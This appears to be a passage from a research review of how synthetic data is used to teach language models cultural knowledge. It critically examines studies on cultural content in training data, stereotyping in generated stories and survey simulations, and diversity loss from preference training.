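Fine-tuning on CultureInstruct raised CulturalBench scores for all seven student models. Qwen2-7B rose from 47.6% to 67.5%, and Qwen2-72B from 65.1% to 74.0%, one point above GPT-4o. However, Pham and colleagues also included several public datasets in the training data, among them a collection of 155,000 social norms and the training portion of CANDLE, another of their benchmarks. These additions may account for much of the gains, especially on CANDLE.

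They also report that their best student beat GPT-4o by 13.07% on average. This figure is the mean of the relative differences on seven scores, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the two scores for questions about etiquette in India and East Asia. Qwen2-72B was far ahead of GPT-4o on both before any fine-tuning, with 77.9 against 59.8 for India and 76.1 against 54.3 for East Asia. Fine-tuning on CultureInstruct added only 0.9 points for India and 2.5 for East Asia.

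The training also lowered Qwen2-7B's score on a test of everyday common sense from 80.0% to 73.6%. Adding general-purpose training examples brought that score back up to 78.6% but lowered the model's CulturalBench score to 62.1%. None of the tests measured whether the student had become more likely to stereotype people. The closest test, on recognising hateful statements, showed almost no change.

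### Regional questions written without a page

*Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for a family of multilingual models from Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided broad cultural themes into narrower topics, which served as the basis for multiple-choice questions. The paper describes no step that gives the generator a web page, so the accuracy of these questions depends on what the generator learned in training.

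Jiang and colleagues added the questions, along with web pages that a model had selected for cultural content, to the training data of a four-billion-parameter model. This raised its score from 62.3 to 63.5 on INCLUDE, from 60.1 to 61.2 on an Indonesian exam benchmark, and from 60.1 to 64.0 on a Turkish one. Because the test combined the questions and pages, we can't tell how much each contributed. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so practice with the format may also have helped.

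For fine-tuning, the same team did start from a source, Wikidata, which is a database of structured facts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote short descriptions of people, places and other items from a given country, then turned them into instructions. Because the results were often dry and formulaic, the team told the model to add background knowledge it could recall. This may well make the answers more useful, but it also encourages the kind of unsourced detail that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' filters were worst at catching.

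## How much cultural content training data holds, and from where

Only about 4% of UPDESH comes from articles that its developers chose for their cultural content. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such content is across ten datasets. The team, from the AI company Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, used the company's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items. They argue that pretraining data covers many cultures, but the data used in later stages (post-training) covers so few that a model may lose some of what it learned.

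### What counts as cultural

The tagger gave each item a subject, a place if the item depended on one, and a single cultural label. The four main labels were:

- knowledge: facts about customs, food or holidays, such as a question about unusual public habits in the Netherlands
- preference: shared values and opinions, such as a user's regret about Brexit
- dynamics: how people behave in a situation, such as which gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt
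- bias: stereotypes and discrimination, such as a question that invites the reader to guess from two people's names which of them avoids drugs

A fifth label, "general culture", covers cultural content that doesn't fit the other four, such as an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. It also covers translation requests, 95% of which the tagger counted as cultural. These requests make up 28% of the items labeled cultural in the post-training data and user chats that Sahu and colleagues pooled, though translating a book passage from Russian to Korean may teach a model very little about Russian or Korean customs.

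To check the tagger, three native speakers labelled 100 prompts in each of six languages, including Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

People agreed only weakly with one another on the cultural labels, with scores from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The tagger's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement was much higher on whether a prompt depended on a place. In every language except Korean, it was at least 0.71 among people and at least 0.85 between the tagger and the majority.

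Sahu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the ambiguity of culture and consider the tags good enough for large trends. That seems fair for big differences, especially since some of the disagreement must be about which kind of culture a prompt contains, which doesn't affect the total. But all the prompts people checked came from one dataset, so we don't know how well the tagger handles web pages. In another test, the tagger labelled every NormAd story as dynamics, and 68% of questions from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, as bias. Its instructions included examples from both datasets, which made this test easier.

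### From 65% to less than 1%

| Dataset | Type | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web pages for pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions, partly synthetic | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts with answers rated by AI, for preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems, partly synthetic | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
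| PRISM | Crowdsourced conversations and preferences | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' chats with AI models | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in cultural content through the stages of training, but the preference set has a larger cultural share than the instruction set that comes before it. The preference set has fewer cultural prompts only because it is much smaller. The Aya Dataset, also used for post-training, has a slightly higher share than the web pages. Post-training data therefore doesn't have to be low in cultural content, since the share depends on what developers collect.

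The figures also come from different kinds of text, because the tagger processed whole web pages but only the prompts in post-training data. A long page is much more likely to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line question is. Sahu and colleagues assume, reasonably, that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a prompt without cultural content can get one too. For example, "Write a story about a wedding" names no country, so the generator picks the setting, and the tags miss any stereotypes it adds.

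The measured shares also depend on sampling. The web sample has 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each other language, so it gives small languages far more weight than the full corpus does. The team left out Dolci's sections on coding and tool use. If none of the untagged items are cultural, the cultural share of the full set is about 8%.

#### Subject matter or synthetic text?

Maths makes up 42% of the tagged instruction prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts, but less than 0.1% of the web pages. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of subjects matters, because

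cultural share = sum over all subjects of (subject's share of the items × cultural share within that subject)

If the instruction set kept its own mix of subjects but each subject were as cultural as it is on the web, 35% of its prompts would be cultural. The choice of subjects would then explain 30 points of the 53-point drop from 65% on the web to 12% in the instruction set. With the web's mix of subjects and the instruction set's cultural share for each subject, 26% would be cultural, and the choice of subjects would explain 14 points. On either calculation, a large part of the decline happens within subjects. The cultural share falls from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts, and from 51% to 7% in finance.

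The study can't show whether synthetic generation caused the rest, because Dolci mixes text from people and models and the tags don't distinguish them. In ShareLM, whose prompts come from users, only 24% of prompts are cultural, compared with 18% of Dolci without the maths. This small gap suggests that prompts are less cultural than web pages whether people or models write them, although ShareLM has its own mix of subjects. A better test would compare human-written and synthetic prompts on the same subject.

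A low share of cultural content isn't necessarily a fault, since most maths problems don't require knowledge of local customs. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much it forgets in post-training. They asked 81 people which tasks most needed cultural awareness, and creative writing, translation and messages ranked highest, but 44 of them lived in the United States or Canada.

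### Which places appear

India is the most common place in both the web sample and the instruction set, and China and the United States are in the top ten of both. Nearly all of the 50 most common places in the web sample are in Asia or Europe, with one each in Africa, South America and North America. Sampling may explain part of India's lead in the web sample, because India has many written languages and every language except English contributed the same number of pages. It can't explain India's lead in the instruction set, which the team sampled evenly.

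Coverage is also uneven among countries that share a language. Among Portuguese web pages with cultural content and a known place, 74% are about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. The United States, Spain and France come next, ahead of Angola and Mozambique, which each have about three times as many people as Portugal. In Spanish, 32% of such pages are about Spain and 13% about Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population. In English, 18% are about the United States, close to its share of the cultural knowledge bases in the Google study.

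Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with English. The number of places kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off, probably because pages in a new language cover similar subjects but describe different places. In Amharic, for example, 73% of the cultural pages with a known place are about Ethiopia. Translated text doesn't add new places in this way, because an English prompt about Texas is still about Texas after it is translated into Amharic.

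Counting places is a poor way to measure balance, since a country that appears once counts as much as India. A better measure is the effective number of places,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is one place's share of the items. Ten equally common places give an N of 10. The published shares give about 7 for Spanish but only 1.8 for Portuguese, however many other countries appear once or twice.

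### Selecting cultural prompts or marking them

Sahu and colleagues then used the tags to train Tiny Aya, a multilingual Cohere model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples.

In one experiment, the finished version of Tiny Aya was fine-tuned further on only the 15% of examples with a cultural label. NormAd accuracy rose by 0.2 points, while scores fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD and by five points on a maths test. This is weak evidence against cultural data in general, because the examples are translations and the 475,000 in the cultural subset probably come from only about 7,000 different English prompts.

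In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the base model on all the examples, adding the tags as text markers after each prompt and before each answer. For "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea", the markers would include "Korea" and "dynamics". They removed the prompt's markers from half of the examples and some of the markers from the rest, so that the model would learn to work without them. With markers, NormAd accuracy rose from 65.4 to 73.4 and BBQ from 41.3 to 47.3, compared with training on the same data without them. BLEnD fell by a point, and the maths score stayed the same.

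Markers therefore seem to help a model use what it has learned about manners, and perhaps avoid stereotypes, without adding any facts. But the markers also included the subject and the task, so the gains may not come from the cultural labels. The NormAd gain also depends on how the model answers. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, markers lowered its multilingual score from 68.6 to 64.7. A model trained with markers starts its answer by naming the place and the type of question, which may work as a very short form of reasoning. All the results come from single runs, and the finished Tiny Aya, which had a larger and more carefully chosen training mixture, scored 67.0 on BBQ without markers.

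Markers can't supply missing material about Angola. For that, developers need better starting material, and three projects have tried different ways to get it.

### Rewriting prompts for each language

*The Art of Asking* translated 10,000 English prompts from real users into each of 12 European languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B rewrote the translations to sound natural, then either adapted them to the local culture or made them harder. In one example, a question about Thanksgiving food becomes a question about *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and then about Christmas in Germany. Gemma also wrote the answers.

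The team measured diversity as the share of word sequences in the text that were unique. Cultural adaptation raised it only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.89 for prompts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for answers. Making the prompts harder lowered their diversity to 0.77, because Gemma added similar requirements to many of them.

The student, a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, improved more clearly. On Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many languages, it scored 52.5% after training on translated prompts and 57.9% after training on culturally adapted ones. Its score rose from 60.5% to 67.0% on questions that depend on culture, and from 67.7% to 70.0% on other questions. Cultural content may not explain the larger gain, because harder prompts with no cultural adaptation raised the score on culture-dependent questions to 66.6%. With just 200 questions in each category, the difference between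 67.0% and 66.6% is too small to be meaningful.

The prompts were balanced across languages by design, although filtering left only 5,287 of the harder prompts in Basque. Nobody measured the balance between cultures or within them. Adapting the prompts could worsen that balance, because Gemma is instructed to replace foreign holidays and idioms with "well-known local equivalents". Thousands of rewritten prompts could then refer to the same few holidays. Setting German prompts in Germany also leaves out Austria and Switzerland.

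### Starting from a school curriculum

Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, took their topics from South Korea's social studies curriculum. They kept the 158 of 357 learning goals that were specific to Korea and had models turn each into casual questions. Each goal had 18 versions of a question in four languages, and four models answered every version at three levels of difficulty. This gave 34,128 examples (158 × 18 × 4 × 3) on 158 topics.

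The table shows Qwen3-14B's percentage scores after training on different data. CLIcK tests knowledge of Korean culture, and KorNAT compares a model's answers to opinion questions with Korean social values. For BLEnD and CulturalBench, the team used only the Korean questions.

| Training data | CLIcK | BLEnD | CulturalBench | KorNAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.7 | 84.2 | 58.5 | 67.9 |
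| CultureBank (TikTok and Reddit) | 61.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Text of the curriculum | 63.3 | 86.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| Questions on goals that GPT-5.2 made up | 63.6 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Questions on goals from the curriculum | 66.2 | 89.1 | 63.4 | 74.4 |

When GPT-5.2 invented the learning goals, the student still got 57% to 88% of the full improvement, depending on the test. The curriculum helped on every test, but most of the benefit came from what the generators already knew and from the question-and-answer format. CultureBank lowered the KorNAT score. Yoo and colleagues suggest this is because its posts often describe how foreigners experience a culture.

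The curriculum supplies topics but few of the facts in the answers. One sample answer gives South Korea's 2023 fertility rate as 0.78 children per woman, but that was the 2022 rate, and the 2023 rate was 0.72.

Human raters and GPT-5.2 both gave the data high marks for "cultural appropriateness", but their criteria included following the South Korean foreign ministry's position on the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the South Korean government. Some answers in Japanese used only the Japanese name, so changing the language had also shifted the answers towards a Japanese viewpoint. Some multilingual answers also left out details of major events, such as the March First Movement, an uprising against Japanese colonial rule.

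A curriculum probably covers law, economics and history more evenly than a web search for traditions would, but Yoo and colleagues didn't test this. A curriculum also presents an officially approved view of the country, and they warn that a model could inherit or amplify the curriculum's biases. They have built a dataset for only one country.

### Searching Wikipedia for concepts that stay in one language

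Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*C-Mining*, 2026) tried to find cultural topics without asking a person or a language model to choose them. They used an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Wikipedia articles about mathematics get similar lists whatever their language, while an article about *jianghu*, a social world with its own moral code in Chinese tradition, gets a list similar mostly to those of articles in Chinese.

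After some filtering for quality, a program groups articles from six languages into clusters. It keeps a cluster of at least five articles if

articles in its most common language / all articles in the cluster > 0.8

A large Qwen model then writes questions and answers from the articles. Zeng and colleagues estimate that searching a million entries this way costs about $11, compared with $1,750 with GPT-4o.

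They also ran a comparison that the CultureManager study lacked, changing only the source pages. Training Qwen3-32B on examples from random Wikipedia articles lowered its score on the harder version of CulturalBench from 44.6 to 43.3 and on BLEnD from 82.6 to 81.1, though two other scores rose. With the selected articles, all four scores rose, with CulturalBench reaching 47.0 and BLEnD 85.8. This is good evidence that the choice of pages matters, at least for cultural knowledge.

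Language experts rated the selected topics as more culturally specific than entries from CultureAtlas in all six languages. The scale gives points when a concept belongs to only one people and outsiders need it explained, so a topic can get full marks even if it isn't a common part of anyone's life. Like the distinctiveness score in CAReDiO, the method favours topics that distinguish one culture from others. If Ostrania shares a wedding custom with neighbours who speak other languages, the program will probably discard it.

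Zeng and colleagues say their method represents the six cultures in a balanced way, but they don't test this. The method found topics at a higher rate in Chinese and Japanese than in the European languages. It also treats each language as one culture, so a set of Spanish topics could come mostly from Spain or mostly from Peru without affecting any of the reported measures.

Running Sahu and colleagues' tagger on all three datasets would show which places they cover and how evenly. It would need to tag the answers as well as the prompts, because a generator can set every wedding in the same country when the prompts don't name one.

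## What aligned models write when asked about a country

Naming a country in the prompt sets the location but doesn't specify details such as what a wedding there is like. Without source text, the model fills in these details from associations with the country that it learned in training. Even with a source, it has to make up any details the page leaves out, and in a story that is nearly all of them.

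Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, tested how much difference the name of a country makes. Five models wrote stories in English on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 in total. Many of the topics, such as corruption, came from international surveys of values, so there was good reason for the stories to differ between countries.

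Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can adapt a story to a country. In templated localisation, the model keeps the plot and swaps details, for example changing Mark to Biren, coffee to tea and baseball to cricket in a story about a customer who returns extra change. In holistic localisation, it writes a different story for the country, such as one for India in which a driver turns round in Mumbai's traffic to return a passenger's bag.

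### Finding the words that mark a country

To tell the two apart, the team first looked for cultural markers, the words that distinguish one country's stories from the rest. They scored each word w for each country c with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(w, c) = log( p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ) / −log p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is how often the word and the country occur together, and p(w) × p(c) is how often they would do so by chance. A score of 0 means no connection, and the maximum is 1.

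The team then trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story and replaced the highest-scoring words with a placeholder. On GPT-4o mini's complete stories, the classifier had an F1 of 0.968. Replacing 11% of the vocabulary reduced this to chance, about 0.005. For the other models, reaching chance took between 9% and 17%. Replacing random words lowered the score more slowly.

This shows that the classifier relied on a fairly small set of words, but the stories may still have differed in other ways. It was trained on complete stories, where a name like Haruto makes subtler clues unnecessary. A classifier trained on masked stories might have found such clues.

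The team then measured how similar the masked stories were. For each pair of stories on the same topic, it divided the number of four-word sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o mini.

| Pairs of stories | Complete text | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| For different countries | 0.0161 | 0.0206 | 0.0080 |
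| For the same country | 0.0217 | 0.0247 | 0.0224 |

With the markers masked, two stories for different countries shared 83% as many sequences as two stories for the same country, with a range of 71% to 89% across the five models. Changing the country therefore changed the remaining wording only a little more than asking for another story for the same country did.

The random masking is less informative. It halved the similarity between countries but hardly affected similarity within them, so the team seems to have masked a different random set of words for each country. That would make stories from different countries look less alike regardless of their plots.

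One shared phrase, "There lived a young boy named" followed by a masked name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. In stories for 163 of them, the child attended a school with a locally themed name. One South Korean school was called Hanbok, the word for traditional Korean dress.

### Which markers match known stereotypes

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with the traits in SeeGULL, the stereotype dataset that the Google team had put in its knowledge base, and found few matches. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the share of markers that matched a SeeGULL trait was highest for Australia, at 1.9%, followed by the United States at 1.3% and India at 1.1%. The matches for India included "mystic", "vegetarian" and "untidy".

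These low shares don't show that the stories were free of stereotypes, because many markers are names of people, foods and places, while SeeGULL mostly lists personal traits. The paper lists six matches for India, where the share was 1.1%, so there were at least 550 Indian markers, most of which could never have matched.

SeeGULL also includes ratings of how offensive each stereotype is. GPT-4o mini's markers included at least one stereotype for 61 countries. On average, the matching words were neutral or inoffensive for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia. The matches included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh, but "witty" and "sophisticated" for China.

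Each average covers only the matching words, so a single word can determine it. The comparison also doesn't account for context. "Violent" could describe a storm in a story for Syria, and "apartheid", which a Llama model used in stories for South Africa, could come from a passage about the country's history. Somebody would have to read the stories to find out whether they promote these stereotypes.

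### One plot for 236 countries

Counting shared phrases also misses plots that recur in different words. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked for recurring plots by reading stories. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, using a prompt that specified only the length and the nationality.

Most of the stories follow one plot. The main character lives in a small town or returns to one, discovers that its traditions are dying or that a developer threatens it, and saves the town by organising a community event. In one Ghanaian story, she arranges a festival and teaches traditional dances to young people absorbed in their phones. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit usually warns her of the danger first. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the American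 titles begin with "The Last Train".

Little about this plot is Norwegian apart from the fjords and the names. Rettberg and Wigers contrast it with the folktales about Askeladden, a boy who leaves his family, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home.

The plot also makes serious conflicts easy to resolve. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, protests spread around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone return. In the Israeli stories, the opponents are typically property developers or unnamed individuals, and a festival or a shared artwork wins over hostile neighbours.

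Rettberg and Wigers suspect that alignment training and the original training data both contribute to this blandness. Training a model to avoid violence and extremism could remove much of what drives a plot. The original training data may also play a part, since the American version resembles the Hallmark channel's romantic films. In a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films, 40% had a heroine who returned to her home town. The two causes can't be separated without stories from the same model before alignment.

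Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for only four countries closely, sampled the others, and had no matching set of human stories. Their prompt was also much shorter than a typical developer's. Still, the three stories about a Mexican family meal in the Google study were nearly as alike, though a different model wrote them from more specific prompts.

### The norms a model writes and the agreement it predicts

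A model that avoids offensive statements about a country may still write about its people in ways that fit the stereotype. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o. They took 20 film plots from each of four countries (China, India, Iran and the United States). For each plot, three people from that country wrote short social norms, such as "It is rude to curse at people", and GPT-4o wrote its own set. Other people from the country then rated both sets.

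The raters found GPT-4o's norms about as accurate as the human ones, except for a small shortfall on China. They judged its norms to be stereotypes significantly less often, but also found them less specific to the country. These two results are connected, because raters were more likely to call a norm a stereotype the more specific it was (the correlation was 0.46), and a norm that holds almost everywhere doesn't distinguish Iranians, for example, from anyone else.

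The instructions may have widened the gap. Liu and colleagues asked people for norms that matched established practice in their country, but asked GPT-4o to explain right and wrong as if to a five-year-old. Adding the country to GPT-4o's prompt made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people are less careful to avoid stereotyping their own group, and that alignment training discourages the model from criticizing any group.

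They then reversed the question and asked GPT-4o to estimate how people from each country would rate 338 norms, from 1 (inaccurate) to 5 (accurate). They selected mostly norms that raters had found highly stereotypical, and they repeated each request 30 times.

GPT-4o's predictions again followed stereotypes. Chinese raters agreed moderately that "It is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4o most often predicted that Chinese people would disagree. When the prompt named no country, it predicted strong agreement. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that society discourages young bachelors from living alone, although the Iranian raters were divided.

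Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hid the model's biases without removing them. This is plausible because alignment training mostly rewards or penalises written responses. A sentence claiming that Chinese people don't mind overwork might get a low score in training, so the model learns not to write it, but the number 2 on a rating scale contains nothing offensive to penalise. The association behind the sentence can therefore remain and still affect the model's predictions.

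The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Liu and colleagues didn't test a pre-alignment version of the model, and they present four examples without reporting how many of the 338 norms produced a stereotyped prediction. The Iranian example is also weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked how people from Iran in general would respond, and 30 estimates of a typical answer should be similar even if Iranians disagree. The Chinese example is better evidence because the prediction was on the wrong side of the scale, though only a few people rated each norm, and they lived in North America.

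Some stereotyped predictions were accurate. GPT-4o predicted that Indians would strongly approve of marrying within one's religion, and the Indian raters agreed with that norm, even though they considered it a stereotype.

The format of a request may therefore affect how stereotyped the synthetic data is. A generator can choose a harmless truism when it has to write a norm, but having to label a claim about Germans "True" or "False", as in CultureManager's data, is closer to the reversed task.

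### Flattening and caricature

Predictions about groups can go wrong in two opposite ways. Flattening makes people too alike, either by shrinking the differences between groups or by making the members of one group too uniform. Caricature exaggerates the differences between groups.

Suppose four people in Ostrania and four in the country next door rate the claim that the groom's family should pay for the wedding, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first row of the table shows their real answers, and the other rows show three ways a model could get them wrong.

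| | Ostrania | Next door | Gap between averages | Standard deviation in each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Flattening between countries | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flattening within countries | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Caricature | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the gap between the countries triples and each country becomes more uniform. Stereotypes tend to have both effects, because they give a group a distinctive trait and apply it to every member.

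#### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, devised a measure of flattening and caricature between countries. For each survey question, they average the distributions of answers from all the countries. They then calculate each country's distance from that average with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their score, CDP, is

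CDP = average distance in the simulated data / average distance in the human data

A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. Chae and colleagues had four open models simulate 300 people per country, answering questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and from a personality test in three of them. CDP ranged from 184% to 501% when the prompt described only an average person from the country, and from 14% to 59% when it included a detailed persona with a job, religion, political views and hobbies.

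The prompts explain part of this. Chae and colleagues built the detailed personas for every country from the same list of traits, so their simulated Kenyans and Australians had much the same mix of religions. With the short prompt, all 300 simulated people in a country had identical descriptions, so little in the prompt would make their answers differ.

That uniformity can raise CDP by itself. The four rows of the table score 100%, 0%, 200% and 400%. The third row has the correct gap between averages but still counts as caricature, because uniform answers make the two countries overlap less. Some of the caricature that Chae and colleagues found may therefore be flattening within countries. CDP also ignores direction, so a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Australia's would get the same score.

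Ordinary accuracy measures can fail to show that a prompt makes countries too similar. The detailed personas came closest to the real distribution of answers in six of eight comparisons, but they made countries most alike in all eight. A developer who chose a prompt for its accuracy would usually have picked the detailed personas.

#### Differences within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured how much of the variation within a country survives. For each country and question, the score is

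σ_r = standard deviation of the simulated answers / standard deviation of the real answers

The ideal score is 1, and the third and fourth rows of the table have scores of 0.45. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, including their age, religion and general outlook, and had the models predict each person's answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.65 and Claude Opus 4 0.60. Instruction training cut a Llama model's score from 1.22 to 0.59.

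The most accurate model in the study, which Ziaei trained further on answers to other survey questions, scored 0.50 overall. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread in the Western, industrialised countries, but only 11% in Nigeria.

When a model gives its best guess for each person, its answers will necessarily vary less than real ones. If the descriptions explain a quarter of the variance in real answers, perfect predictions of the average answer for each description would have a σ_r of √0.25, or 0.5. Always choosing a country's most common answer would have given a σ_r of 0, yet it would have been right 63.2% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best model. A low σ_r therefore doesn't prove that a model treats all Nigerians as alike. But a dataset of best guesses would still leave out most minority opinions.

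Other work has found the same lack of variation. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures.

#### How much a group predicts

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measures the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. This share captures both distortions at once. In the table, country explains 17% of the variation in the real answers and 90% in the caricature.

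Two Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated answers to survey questions from the United States and 63 countries. The models exaggerated the influence of group membership for nearly every combination of question and group. Among real Americans, for example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to about 67%. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

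These simulations gave the models a few demographic facts about each person, much as a developer might when requesting training examples from many viewpoints. Asking for "a rural Ostranian grandmother" could add a new viewpoint to the dataset, or just the model's stereotype of such a woman.

### Statements that native speakers mostly accepted

Not all the evidence points to stereotyping. Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements about everyday customs from memory. These statements form a "cultural commonsense knowledge graph", which links actions in if–then chains. GPT-4o first wrote statements on topics such as food, weddings and death, then broke some of them into smaller steps and added what would happen next. This produced about 37,000 statements in English and 17,000 in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Indonesian.

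Two native speakers from each country, all of whom had lived there for at least ten years, judged samples of the statements. The table gives the percentage of favourable judgments. The last column covers only the 30 statements on weddings and death and leaves out England.

| Country and language | Specific to the culture | Correct | Free of overgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | – |
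| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 93.3 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 98.3 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 90.0 |

The results for China are the best evidence that a model can write about a culture without stereotyping it, since most of the English statements about China were specific to the culture. By contrast, the raters may have found few overgeneralisations in the Arabic statements about Egypt because so few of those statements were specifically Egyptian. The samples are small, though. Even if one statement in ten overgeneralised, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time.

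This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' reversed test. In both studies, people found few stereotypes in the statements GPT-4o wrote in its own words. Tonga and colleagues never had GPT-4o predict who would agree with the statements.

English statements were correct more often than local-language ones for all four countries, and specific to the culture more often for three. They also contained fewer overgeneralisations for every country except China, where neither language had any. Bhutani and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 Turbo gave more stereotyped answers in local languages than in English. A developer who generates data in the local language to make it more authentic may therefore get text that is less accurate and more stereotyped.

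However, the local-language statements were sometimes more useful. Tonga and colleagues added relevant statements to the prompts of small models before testing them on Arab culture. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.6% with English statements and to 59.6% with Arabic ones. Across all the models, the Arabic statements raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the English ones lowered it by 0.7 points.

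Adding one chain of actions to the prompt also improved stories. Native speakers rated English stories about China, Indonesia and Egypt as more culturally relevant with the chain, for each of three small models and each country. For one Llama model's stories about Egypt, the average rating rose from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. A chain describes what people do and in what order, so it may give a model material for a different plot as well as different names.

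## Base and aligned models compared as data generators

Rettberg and Wigers suspected that alignment training helped make GPT-4o mini's stories so alike, but they had no stories from before that training to compare them with. Other researchers have given the same task to a base model and its aligned version, usually called the instruct model. They mostly used maths problems, emails, film reviews and factual questions, not cultural material.

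### How to measure diversity

A common measure of diversity is the average similarity over every pair of texts in a dataset. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a lower average means more diversity. Topic coverage is the number of topics on a fixed list that appear at least once in the dataset. If there is no such list, a program can group similar answers into clusters and count the clusters.

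Suppose a developer asks an instruct model and a base model ten times each for a sentence about weddings in Ostrania. Assume that two sentences have a similarity of 0.9 if they express the same idea and 0.7 if they express different ideas.

| | Instruct model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Village feast (7), silver bracelet (2), town-hall ceremony (1) | Village feast (2), eight other ideas (1 each) |
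| Clusters | 3 | 9 |
| Average similarity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Unusable sentences | 0 | 3 |
| Clusters among usable sentences | 3 | 6 |

Ten sentences make 45 pairs. In the instruct model's set, 22 pairs share an idea and score 0.9 each, while the other 23 score 0.7, so the average is (22 × 0.9 + 23 × 0.7) / 45, or 0.80. The base model's set has three times as many ideas, but its average is only 0.10 lower. Three of the base model's sentences are useless: a hotel advertisement, a sentence that breaks off, and one about another country. If eight were useless, the base model would have at most two usable ideas, fewer than the instruct model.

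### Why preference training narrows output

In preference training, people or models compare answers, and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers that a base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the bias is in the preferences.

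A simple model of the training shows the effect. In the standard theory, it moves the model towards

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If annotators add a bonus of α × log(old probability) for typical text, equally good answers end up with

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose three equally good answers start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β. Their probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

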